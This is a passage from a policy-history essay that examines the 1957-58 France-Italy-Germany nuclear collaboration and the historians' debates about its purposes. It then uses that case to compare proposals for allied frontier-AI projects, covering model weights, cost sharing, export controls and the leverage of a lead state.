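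German money would again raise the problem of how much control Germany should get in return, as McCone and Seaborg foresaw in 1963. Macron has avoided the problem so far by not asking for money. Merz has said the cooperation might eventually lead to a new strategic doctrine, but that it is too early to tell.

He may not have Macron as a partner for long. France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, and To Vima describes Marine Le Pen, the far-right leader, as a leading contender. Her party officially opposes sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Macron has not offered to share it, so she could keep the present arrangement without contradicting herself. She could also end it, since the steering group rests on a declaration by two leaders. They invoked the Treaty of Aachen, which both parliaments approved, but that treaty does not explicitly mention nuclear deterrence. If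 she did end the arrangement, Germany would lose its consultations and its place in the exercises, though it would not have paid for any French warheads.

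## What historians think the project was for

Historians broadly agree on what the three governments signed and when the nuclear work stopped, but disagree about what the ministers hoped to gain. Some think they really wanted a shared bomb. Others think the project was meant to put pressure on Washington or to let France restrain Germany, or that it was a conventional arms partnership whose nuclear side later writers have exaggerated. The disagreement affects whether one thinks F-I-G would probably have kept West Germany and Italy from building their own bombs or given them a route to nuclear weapons.

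### How the evidence came out

Franz Josef Strauss described the agreements in his memoirs, published in 1989, a year after his death. In 1990 the *Revue d'histoire diplomatique* published four studies of the talks in one volume (listed by Beatrice Heuser in the *Journal of European Integration History*, 1995). Maurice Vaïsse wrote about the agreements between Strauss and Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Colette Barbier about the three-power negotiations, Eckart Conze about the German view and Leopoldo Nuti about Italy. Vaïsse and Nuti both belonged to the Nuclear History Program, a network that American, British, West German and French researchers set up in 1986. Barbier's article is still the usual source for the council at which de Gaulle suspended the nuclear work.

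The protocol of November 1957 appeared in 1991, in a volume of French diplomatic papers that Vaïsse directed. Georges-Henri Soutou's *L'Alliance incertaine* followed in 1996. Badalassi and Gloriant describe it as the first book on Franco-German nuclear relations to use archives from both countries, and note that it has not been translated into English. Nuti's *The F-I-G Story Revisited* (1998) covered the interaction between the three countries and the United States, and he returned to the subject in his 2007 history of Italian nuclear weapons policy.

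Italian politicians and diplomats then supplied a good deal of new material. Paolo Emilio Taviani's memoirs were published in 2002, and the diaries of Manlio Brosio and Amintore Fanfani were published between 2008 and 2011. Massimiliano Moretti used these, along with uncatalogued military papers from the Italian state archive, for his chapter in Bini and Londero (2017). Jenny Raflik wrote the chapter on the collaboration in Badalassi and Gloriant's 2022 volume.

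Important files remain closed. French law restricts defence secrets for fifty years, and permanently closes any file that would help someone design, make, use or locate a nuclear weapon. The archivist Marion Soutet explained at a 2024 conference that, until 2021, even papers more than fifty years old needed formal declassification if they had once been secret (*La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle*, CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle, 2025). The French military archive at Vincennes approved Moretti's many requests for early access to three-power papers, except those of a working group on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He found Italian archives even more restrictive. Some of the American telegrams he used still have passages removed.

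Under the fifty-year rule, the last papers of the Tripartite Military Committee should have become available by about 2024. The permanent rule has no end date, and it would cover any technical plan the three countries drew up for a joint bomb. Historians are therefore least likely to see that document, and its absence from the published record is only weak evidence that it never existed.

### Sharing the bomb in earnest

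Soutou is the historian most convinced that the nuclear project was real. He called the three-power agreement "very serious" and said that its aim was to build an atomic weapon, according to the proceedings of the 2024 conference published by CEA - Fondation Charles de Gaulle. He argued that the governments before de Gaulle did not yet treat the bomb as a matter of absolute national independence. In September 1954 the French defence committee concluded that France would be "totally marginalised" without nuclear weapons. The committee was worried about France's place in NATO, and a shared bomb could have addressed that concern. In 1957 France also agreed to take short-range American nuclear rockets, which a government set on complete independence is unlikely to have done.

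Soutou added that the bomb was still far beyond French means in 1957. That overstates the difficulty of a plutonium bomb, which France tested 27 months after the protocol. It is much more accurate for weapon-grade uranium and the hydrogen bomb, both of which took France about another decade.

The best evidence that the project was serious is its financing. Three ministers agreed to fund an enrichment plant, and Italian officials then bargained over lire per year and kilograms of uranium. They would have had little reason to negotiate such details if the project were only a gesture.

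Some of the people involved also kept arguing for a European bomb long after they could gain anything from F-I-G. Maurice Faure, who took the French proposal to Adenauer in November 1957, was president of France's Radical Party when he told an audience in Lille in December 1963 that nuclear defence was possible and desirable for Europe as a whole, but that France could not manage it alone. Heuser, who quotes the speech in the *Journal of European Integration History*, shows that other parliamentarians held similar views. The WEU's parliamentary assembly voted for a European nuclear force in December 1959, and in November 1963 the French Senate voted 169 to 64 against funding the national one.

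Brosio, Italy's ambassador in Washington when the ministers signed, was just as persistent. Moretti describes him as almost obsessed with the idea. In February 1960 he reminded his colleagues of the protocol, knowing that this would make him unpopular. In May 1962 he heard that many people in Rome, including Fanfani, thought a European nuclear weapon could do more than anything else to unite Europe. In 1963 he opposed the multilateral NATO force because he thought it would spoil the chances of building one.

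But someone has to decide when to use a shared bomb, and the partners had not chosen anyone. Heuser points out that even supporters of a European force thought it needed a political union first. Faure himself spoke in Lille of a "politically united" Europe. F-I-G had only three defence ministers and a committee of officers. Either the ministers were leaving the hardest question for later, or they did not really expect to reach it.

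In 1962 and 1963, de Gaulle's ministers repeatedly said that a European nuclear force would be worth considering once Europe had a political union. Heuser thinks they can be accused of hypocrisy, because de Gaulle would never have given up French sovereignty to such a union. Félix Gaillard's ministers had earlier gone beyond talk by signing two agreements and accepting partners in a real plant. They probably wanted a joint nuclear programme, but it is less clear that they had decided to give anyone a bomb.

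### Pressure on Washington

In *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, Nuti gives a very different account of Italy's part. He writes that one can safely assume that F-I-G was, for Italy at least, "just one more way to put pressure on the US" to share its nuclear weapons. F-I-G was Italy's only nuclear effort of the 1950s that did not rely on close cooperation with the Americans.

Soutou writes that the more cautious participants in all three countries wanted, at a minimum, to persuade the United States to supply Europeans with nuclear weapons. Gaillard's cabinet had made joint production conditional on continued American and British discrimination, which fits this reading. According to CEA - Fondation Charles de Gaulle, Raflik told the 2024 conference that French leaders before de Gaulle had treated the nuclear programme mainly as a way to gain influence in European and Atlantic bodies.

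Italy is a good test of the idea because it was negotiating over F-I-G and American missiles at the same time. It accepted the missiles in January 1958. Taviani later conceded that Fanfani, who became prime minister that July, might have linked the two. Italy concluded the missile deal soon after F-I-G lost its nuclear part, which also fits the idea, though it might well have taken the missiles anyway.

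Moretti objects that the collaboration was too broad and lasted too long to have been only a bargaining device. The Americans made a concession in the first month, but the three countries' committees went on meeting for fifteen years. He thinks Italy wanted European military cooperation for its own sake and saw an American counter-offer as a welcome side effect.

The April 1958 agreement is also hard to explain if the partners only wanted a better American offer. They should have had less reason to continue after the NATO summit of December 1957, but they agreed to fund an enrichment plant. Perhaps they thought they could still get more, since the Americans were keeping custody of the warheads.

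They may also have wanted insurance against being abandoned by Washington. A government could start such a project either to influence Washington or because it feared abandonment, but only the fear would give it a reason to continue after Washington made concessions. Badalassi and Gloriant find that France and West Germany drew closer on strategy each time the American guarantee looked weak: in 1957–58, during the Berlin crisis of the early 1960s, and in the 1980s. A desire for insurance explains that pattern at least as well as a desire to put pressure on Washington.

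Nuti later put the point less sharply. In his chapter in Bini and Londero, he describes European nuclear cooperation as a "parallel track" that Italy followed because it doubted that the Americans would fully share their technology. He says Italian policymakers sometimes saw a European bomb as an alternative to an American arrangement and sometimes as a way to strengthen Europe's role in the alliance. This view fits the April signature better than the idea that the project was only a means of pressure.

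### Partners who wanted to restrain each other

French ministers also wanted West Germany in a joint project so that they could watch it. Many French officials expected the country to become capable of making a bomb despite what it had promised in 1954. France could try to forbid a German programme, which would become harder as Germany recovered, or offer an alternative that made one unnecessary. Euratom would supervise civilian nuclear work, while a military partnership would keep the bomb-making in France and let the French see what German engineers were doing.

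Some of the evidence for this predates F-I-G. In 1955 French diplomats recommended a European atomic community partly because it could keep Germany from pursuing atomic work alone. The later project's layout also fits the theory, since the reactors, the test site and the planned enrichment plant were all under French control. West Germany would have contributed money and skill without getting a complete production line of its own.

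However, the French did much to encourage the ambition they were supposedly containing. In 1956 Faure himself raised the idea of German atomic weapons with Adenauer. A government concerned only with control could have kept quiet and relied on the 1954 promise, which the other WEU members were also monitoring. Badalassi and Gloriant criticise historians more generally for explaining French policy by a wish to stay superior to Germany. They see a mixture of superiority and partnership, which seems right for 1957. The prospect of control probably made the partnership acceptable to French officials who disliked it, but does not explain why ministers offered so much.

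The Italians hoped to restrain France. Pietro Quaroni described their fullest plan for this in a letter to Foreign Minister Giuseppe Pella on 28 March 1958. France had weak governments and was fighting a war in Algeria, and Quaroni thought Italy and Germany might help it overcome these problems from within a political alliance built on the arms agreement.

Vittorio Zoppi wrote to Pella on 16 April, the day after Gaillard's government fell, that he doubted this would restrain France. Moretti calls him the most critical of the diplomats and probably the most realistic. De Gaulle's decision two months later strongly supports Zoppi's view. He stopped the nuclear work without asking Italy or Germany, and neither had a say over France that he was bound to respect.

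The Italian government still pursued a weaker version of the plan in a circular to several embassies on 9 September 1958, but the nuclear part had stopped by then, so the plan was no longer a way to influence a shared bomb.

### A partnership in ordinary weapons

Moretti thinks historians have concentrated too much on the bomb, partly because of a line in Taviani's memoirs. Taviani wrote that the partners dealt with "many issues regarding conventional weapons" and also discussed a possible European atomic defence. Moretti takes this to mean that the conventional talks were more numerous and less vague than the nuclear ones.

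He concludes that F-I-G was a sincere and far-reaching collaboration whose history may matter more for European integration than for nuclear weapons. He admits that this depends on treating the work before and after de Gaulle's return as a single project, which others could dispute. They could argue that de Gaulle was able to remove one part and leave the other alone only because the two were separable.

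The number of meetings is also a poor measure of what mattered to the ministers. Tanks and transport aircraft generate more paperwork than a bomb that nobody built. The ministers announced the conventional work but hid the nuclear work, which they would not have done if it were minor. Archives release papers about tanks after fifty years but may never release the most revealing papers about nuclear weapons, so historians who rely on open files will tend to conclude that the partnership was conventional.

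Moretti is surely right that F-I-G was more than a bomb project and that the nuclear research of the time was probably modest. He is less convincing if he means that the nuclear part was marginal in 1957 and 1958, because the enrichment plant was the most expensive thing the three countries are known to have agreed to pay for in those years.

### Taviani's explanations

Most of this disagreement is easier to accept if the project had several purposes. France wanted money and technical help for its nuclear programme, and the arrangement also gave it some control over West Germany. West Germany wanted weapons as modern as its allies' and some protection against American withdrawal, while Italy wanted to be included.

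Taviani, a minister who signed both agreements, at different times supported almost every explanation that historians have since offered.

Taviani's own statements support different interpretations. In January 1958 he described national stockpiles of warheads to the Americans, which suggests that the three countries really meant to build a joint bomb. He also told them he hoped Washington would help France to share its weapons, which suggests that the project was meant to put pressure on Washington. He called Italy's role political "ballast", which recalls Quaroni's wish to steady France. His memoirs put conventional weapons first, which supports Moretti. None of these statements is reliable enough to support a case on its own. Taviani made the first three to Americans with whom he was also negotiating over missiles, and he wrote the last more than forty years later, when a plan for a German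 and Italian share in the bomb would have embarrassed him.

His actions were more consistent than his statements. He signed in November, accepted American missiles in January and signed again in April. In 1967 he argued against a national Italian bomb. He seems to have wanted Italy to belong to whatever nuclear arrangement was available. Moretti cites a similar view from David Zellerbach, the American ambassador, who thought in 1958 that the Italians did not want to be left out of an F-I-G nuclear scheme, although they could contribute "neither substantial funds nor great technical talent".

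This supports much of Nuti's argument, since an Italy that wanted to be included would happily have accepted a better American offer. It does not show that the Germans thought the same way, or the French, who had a programme to pay for. Strauss's aims are less clear. Heuser writes in the *Journal of European Integration History* that Strauss was already worried in 1958 that nuclear parity might tempt the Soviet Union into a fast conventional attack on Western Europe. Yet at the end of 1961 he was still arguing for a NATO body with sovereign powers of decision, which suggests that he would have preferred a share in the alliance's weapons if the Americans had offered a real one.

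### How political scientists classify West Germany

Whether F-I-G would have prevented national bombs depends heavily on whether West Germany was going to build one. Political scientists often classify countries by whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. West Germany never acquired any, but scholars disagree about how serious its interest was and why it stopped short.

Badalassi and Gloriant describe an "alarmist" school, mainly American and strongest in the 1990s, which held that West Germany had real nuclear ambitions in the 1950s and 1960s. They trace this view to Soviet propaganda and to fears in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations. A more recent "realist" version emphasises "alliance coercion", arguing that West Germany accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the United States, its ally, forced it to give up its nuclear ambitions, and that it would otherwise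 have kept the option of nuclear weapons open.

Andreas Lutsch, in a chapter of the same volume, classifies the country differently, finding no national nuclear ambition under Adenauer. He attributes West German restraint to the danger of acting without American approval. He also argues that American help for the French bomb would not have had a decisive effect on German choices, although many officials in Washington expected a French bomb to lead to a German one. In another chapter, Benedikt Schoenborn explains the later renunciation of nuclear weapons as a result of Willy Brandt's belief that the Nazi past obliged Germany to give them up.

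The two camps rely on different kinds of evidence. Alarmists can cite Adenauer's statements in cabinet in 1956, the agreements his ministers signed in 1957 and 1958, and the fears of foreign governments. Lutsch can cite the fact that West Germany did not start a national programme. Adenauer also had a reason to sound more interested in nuclear weapons than he was. Badalassi and Gloriant note that he wanted to keep his country's non-nuclear status as a bargaining chip for any future talks with Moscow on reunification. A promise to abstain would have had no bargaining value if everyone already took it for granted.

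On the stages above, West Germany appears to have been exploring nuclear weapons in 1957–58. It discussed them at the highest level and agreed to help pay for a plant that could make material for them, but "pursuing" would be too strong because it had no weapons laboratory and had not decided to build a bomb of its own. These categories suit national programmes best, however, and fit F-I-G awkwardly. A government that pays for almost half of a weapons-related plant in another country is doing more than exploring, yet it may not intend to make a bomb itself.

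Nuti suggests a further category for Italy, the "hedging state", though he puts a question mark after the term in his title in Bini and Londero. Such a state stops short of a bomb but keeps the ability to build one later. He applies the term mainly to the years around the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when Italy expanded its work on enrichment and naval reactors. He finds that Italian leaders repeatedly ruled out a national bomb in the 1950s. Whenever the Supreme Defence Council discussed the matter, it concluded that no European member of NATO could afford an effective deterrent by itself.

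### Containment or a way in

One argument for the containment view is that F-I-G would have kept the most sensitive work in France and given France's partners less reason to repeat it. West Germany would not have received a plant, an important difference from the help France gave Israel in these years and Pakistan later. Israel received a reactor and a plutonium plant on its own soil. France sold Pakistan a similar plant in 1976 and withheld the equipment two years later, but had apparently already handed over the plans. Soutou writes that the Israeli bomb certainly owes much to France, and that the Pakistani one probably does.

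Anything German engineers learned at Pierrelatte would also have been of limited use at first. Soutou concludes from the American advice France received in the 1970s that such help is useful only to a country that has already made a great effort and discovered the essentials for itself. West Germany had made no such effort on weapons.

The 1960s offer a partial test of whether access to nuclear weapons reduces the wish for a national bomb. West Germany and Italy both received American weapons under dual key, and neither built its own, which is encouraging for the containment argument. But both went on to support the multilateral force because they wanted more than this, and in 1967 President Saragat seemed ready to back an Italian bomb. A share in French weapons might well have had the same mixed effect.

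A larger weakness in the case for containment is that it assumes there was a national programme to prevent. France was going to build a bomb with or without its partners, and their money would have helped. West Germany and Italy had no bomb programmes, and if Lutsch and Nuti are right, neither was about to start one. F-I-G would mostly have given those two countries nuclear access they did not yet have.

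A French planner in 1957 could not have known this. Suppose he thought West Germany had a one in five chance of building its own bomb within fifteen years, and that a shared project would halve that chance. The project would then have lowered it by ten percentage points, but France would have had to give West Germany some access to nuclear weapons even in the four cases in five where it would never have built any. He might still have thought this worthwhile, since a bomb under French dual key is much less alarming than an independent German one. But Moscow might not have cared about the difference, and a Soviet reaction was the danger de Gaulle stressed.

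On balance, F-I-G would have been more likely to spread nuclear weapons than to prevent their spread. West Germany would have gained access to a shared weapon, though this would have done little for a German national programme in the short run. Over a longer period it would have weakened the political barrier to such a programme, since a country that had openly held French bombs for ten years could more easily have argued for making its own.

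Italy's share of the uranium is the hardest part of the project to explain as containment. A French government could have kept its bombs at home and refused to turn the second key. But after delivering 60 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to Italy, it would have had to rely on the contract and Italian goodwill to control what Italy did with it.

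## What the case suggests about allied AI projects

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed that allied governments build advanced AI together. Under some of their plans, a partner could leave with the most valuable thing the project makes, which is the same problem Italy's 60 kilograms of uranium would have posed for France.

AI researchers do not seem to have discussed F-I-G. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the Manhattan Project, the failed post-war plans for international control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the review does not mention the collaboration of 1957–58. The comparison here is therefore an inference from the history rather than a finding from that literature. Hatz argues that such comparisons can help even where the technologies differ, because it is useful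 to learn why an old arrangement would fail for AI. F-I-G, a single case that ended before anyone had built anything, suits this modest purpose.

### What entry means in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. To make one, a developer runs a very large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, or train it further to change its behaviour.

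A state that can train a frontier model has entered the field most fully, because it can also train the next one. A state that holds the weights of someone else's model can use it without permission, much as West Germany could have used French bombs if France had handed them over without keeping a second key. A state with only assured use can count on running the model but cannot copy or alter it.

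Ordinary customers do not have assured use. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that the government was worried about domestic cybersecurity and had not seriously considered the effect on allies. Allies may find this oversight more worrying than a deliberate threat, because good relations with Washington would not have prevented it.

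Weights also lose their value quickly. Italy's uranium would have lasted indefinitely, whereas Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier with one model helps for about three months. A state that only holds weights has to keep receiving new ones or fall behind. A shared AI project would therefore keep some leverage over its members after delivery, which France would not have had over Italy.

### Where European and open-weight developers stand

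European developers have not caught up with the leading AI companies. Brookings reported in September 2026 that Mistral, a French company, was still developing models but had also begun hosting other firms' models and selling computing capacity. Mistral relied increasingly on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. Leicht wrote in June that neither Mistral nor Cohere and Aleph Alpha had come anywhere close to matching the leaders. Four South Korean models were on a list of notable models in the first half of 2026, but Brookings does not rate them as equal to the best American and Chinese systems.

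Pooled AI development has barely begun. About 30 researchers and institutional representatives met in Paris in May to plan Project Tapestry, a test of whether institutions in several countries can develop a frontier-scale model together, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*.

Open-weight developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Brookings describes the Chinese weights as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain. Any state with enough chips can therefore already have near-frontier weights without joining a project. But downloading them does not give it the ability to train such a model, or any assurance that the releases will continue.

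### Three proposals

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing capacity, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Its case against national programmes is mainly about cost. It projects that the cost of the leading training run will grow from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A country that backed a national champion would duplicate its neighbours' spending and probably still end up behind. If the countries shared a model, their companies could concentrate on adapting it. This is a reason to think national programmes are pointless, but the paper does not ask members to give them up.

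Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would put the United States in charge of a partnership with its allies and the leading companies. Belfield compares it to the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' access depends partly on what they contribute. The US government would probably make the main decisions after informing or consulting the others. National and private programmes would join for access to the newest chips rather than because of a ban. Manufacturers would sell those chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the shared project.

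Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposed organisation would copy Intelsat, the international body that countries founded to set up and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) justifies this choice on the grounds that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

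Members would not train any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the organisation's approval. Non-members that also held back would receive cheap access, some of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that went ahead would lose AI-related trade. Forethought, a research organisation, says it tentatively supports the idea.

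| | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | United States, democratic allies and companies | Nine founders including the United States; others can buy in |
| Money | Cash or contributions in kind | Governments and companies share the cost | Equity: United States 52 per cent, other founders 15 per cent together |
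| Model weights | Founders decide; licensing is the working assumption | Central access, or copies for licensed national bodies | Encrypted, with a part for each founder |
| National programmes | Too expensive to compete | Drawn in through chip sales | Members stop frontier training outside the project |

Only Forethought makes membership conditional on giving up independent frontier training. F-I-G had no such condition, as far as historians report.

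### Paying for a share of the output

Italy was to receive a fixed weight of uranium in return for its money. The AI proposals also link benefits to contributions. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members' licensing rights and access could rise with what they put in, and Brookings recommends a similar "contribution-for-access" rule.

Every kilogram of uranium for Italy would have been a kilogram less for France, but each partner in an AI project can have a copy of the model's weights, so a state that paid 10 per cent of the bill could still receive the whole model. The leading cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would cost $20.6 billion for a state buying it alone, or about $2 billion for a tenth share. Leicht puts the cost of a full programme that makes a serious attempt to reach the frontier at roughly $500 billion over four years, a tenth of which is $50 billion.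 On either figure, sharing the weights would give a small partner much cheaper access than Italy's terms did.

The loss of model weights is also harder to notice than the loss of uranium, because someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on a one-terabyte drive.

Belfield compares the transfer of model weights to licensed national bodies with a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. This comes closer than any other proposal to the plant at Pierrelatte, but the comparison is too reassuring, because a state has to enrich reactor fuel much further before it can make a bomb, whereas weights are the finished product. Belfield does recognise that inspectors would have to stop the national bodies from copying the model or training it to do dangerous things.

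Forethought would require six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could unlock the encrypted weights. The weights would then be more like uranium in a vault with several locks. However, the project has to decrypt a model in some form to run it, and Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

### Working where a restriction does not apply

F-I-G relied on the narrow wording of Adenauer's 1954 promise, which ruled out only manufacture at home. No state has made a comparable promise about AI. Governments have mostly asked for checks on the technology. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, governments declared a shared interest in advanced AI that is "widely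 available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

A bridge power that helped to train a frontier model would not have to get round a ban like West Germany's. This large difference from 1957 makes a joint project more respectable, but it also means that worried neighbours would have no promise to hold the bridge power to.

The most important restrictions at present are American, and they still apply when the work moves abroad. Brookings notes that US rules cover even some chip-making equipment that other countries produce with American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which exposes it to American jurisdiction even in Japan. Choosing a site in France got round Adenauer's promise, but it would not have worked against a rule that applied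 to the equipment wherever it was used.

Location would matter more if states adopted new limits. Belfield already worries about "compute havens", countries that would host unregulated training. Forethought's draft treaty has a gap much like the one in the Paris Agreements. It limits what members train but does not mention paying for training in a non-member state or importing the resulting weights. Forethought offers the text only as a plain-English sketch, so negotiators could easily close the gap.

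### What a departing partner would keep

F-I-G ended too soon to show what a partner would have gained for its own national programme. The Manhattan Project is a better guide. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave it research and some scientists, and that the United States shut them out after the war. Britain later built its own bomb, but Canada never did. This suggests that experience from a joint project can help a national programme, but a government still has to want the programme and pay for it.

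AI know-how is probably easier to transfer than diffusion technology was in 1958. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading developers protect their methods as trade secrets and file few patents. The partnership they describe would need rules for sharing the secrets it developed, and this would give every member a reason to learn those secrets. Leicht treats recruitment from American laboratories as a way to acquire their methods, calling it "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". The project Leicht describes would have about 3,000 technical staff. A member that withdrew after two years could invite its nationals home, and they would know how the project had trained its models.

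People who left an allied AI project might not have the chips to use what they knew. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union 5 per cent. German engineers leaving Pierrelatte would also have lacked the equipment to use their knowledge. Leicht also expects know-how to move less freely as laboratories separate their teams and AI agents do more of the research.

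Abecassis and colleagues see a reason to invest in the partnership even if it failed to reach the frontier, because its skills, datasets and infrastructure would remain. For a government that wants fewer independent frontier developers, this is a drawback, since a failed project could leave several members better able to start again alone.

### If the lead state changes its mind

De Gaulle could stop F-I-G's nuclear work on his own because France controlled all the sites. Belfield's project would leave America's partners in much the same position. Its computing clusters would be in the United States under American security, and an ally that disliked a decision could only object or leave.

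Forethought's proposal includes more precautions against an American withdrawal. Half the computing capacity would be in other founding countries, every founding country's leader would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and the United States would need five other founders to unlock the weights. If a future president tried to take over the project, the others could in principle shut down the American data centres, unlock the weights with six votes and continue with their half of the chips. West Germany and Italy had no comparable safeguards in 1958.

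These precautions would protect the existing model better than the ability to make new ones. Forethought proposes contracting out the development to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so much of the know-how would be in American firms. The United States could start again alone, as France did, while the other founders might struggle to train a successor.

A project without the United States would have no obvious leader, which would reduce this danger. Leicht suggests spreading the clusters and offices across several countries and making members forfeit their initial investment if they leave early. This penalty would deter the host of a large cluster less than a state that had contributed only money, since the host could lose its equity but keep the buildings and chips. It would not have restrained de Gaulle, because he kept the plant. Nearly every member state would hold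 a national election during the four-year construction period. Leicht expects some members to waver and concludes that governments will not attempt the project.

### When an outside power makes a rival offer

The American warhead offer of December 1957 did not stop the F-I-G countries from signing the enrichment agreement the following April, but it gave West Germany and Italy an alternative after de Gaulle's decision. Washington now offers its allies Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing capacity and AI models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings thinks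 the immediate target was a new Chinese organisation, but notes that the wording could also cover an independent allied effort. In 1958 Italy could agree both to host American missiles and to help pay for a French plant, but a rule like this would have made it choose between them.

Washington could also approach members one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that London would refuse. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). That scheme might become an offer of this kind. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects such bargains, arguing that tying European industry to American laboratories would deepen Europe's dependence.

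The United States has more leverage than it had in 1957, because a coalition would need to buy American-designed chips. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold the European machines that chip-makers need. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a threat because it would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid. The threat might work once, but it would be a poor basis for a project that had to keep buying chips for years.

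Cheap Chinese models are a different sort of rival offer, similar to the cheap American reactor fuel that undercut the plan for a Euratom enrichment plant. In Brookings' view, open-weight models already weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments will probably press developers to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. If that happens, a country that relies on free models could lose its supply when it most wants them.

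### Private companies in the lead

Governments and state bodies ran F-I-G, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the equipment. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Union's tender for up to seven large AI computing centres offers at most €10 billion of public money. Even if a group of European governments merged all their national programmes, the frontier companies could be almost unaffected.

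Companies also let governments share the proceeds without sharing the technology. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes a company in which foreigners could hold shares, with legal protections that would make it difficult and costly for the host government to seize. Shareholders would receive profits, but the host could still regulate the company or halt its work on more advanced models. A foreign government that held shares would have a financial stake, but not entry in any of the senses above.

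### Could a shared project still slow entry?

A shared project might slow national programmes by taking their people and chips. Leicht's plan would spend about $25 billion to buy roughly half of the existing AI sector in the member countries, and would take over government supercomputers. Members would have far fewer resources to build their own models while the project lasted. Belfield's chip arrangement would have a similar effect, which could be stronger because it would also limit private companies. F-I-G could not have worked this way because West Germany and Italy had no bomb programmes to absorb.

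Some plans for sharing would not do this. The Brookings plan would let members keep their national projects and their partnerships with American or Chinese firms. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends joint public purchasing and common standards, which could help governments that mainly want reliable use of AI and do not care who trains the model.

Whether sharing limits entry also depends on whether members would otherwise have built their own programmes. The case for F-I-G as containment was weak on this point, and the same problem arises for allied AI projects. Abecassis and colleagues say that no bridge power can sustain a frontier programme alone. If so, their partnership would prevent few national programmes and might create a new frontier developer.

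In an invented example, six countries each have a 5 per cent chance of training a frontier model alone within five years, so an average of 0.3 of them would succeed. A shared project that replaces their separate efforts has a 40 per cent chance of success. If it keeps the weights in one place, the expected number of new developers is 0.4, little different from 0.3. If it gives every member a copy, an average of 2.4 countries would hold frontier weights. Whatever the exact probabilities, sharing copies raises the expected number of holders whenever the joint project is more likely to succeed than each country would be alone.

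Not all of those countries could train the next model, and they might be responsible owners of the weights. But a coalition that wants to limit the spread of frontier AI would do better to offer members guaranteed use of the models than copies of the weights. It would then have to persuade them that the guarantee was reliable, which is hard if one government controls the chips and data centres.

An American-led project would more plausibly slow the entry of new AI developers, because American companies are already at the frontier and the project would not have to create one. It could also give allies a reason not to build their own. Dual-key arrangements had offered West Germany and Italy a similar reason not to build nuclear weapons, though both kept asking for a larger say over them.
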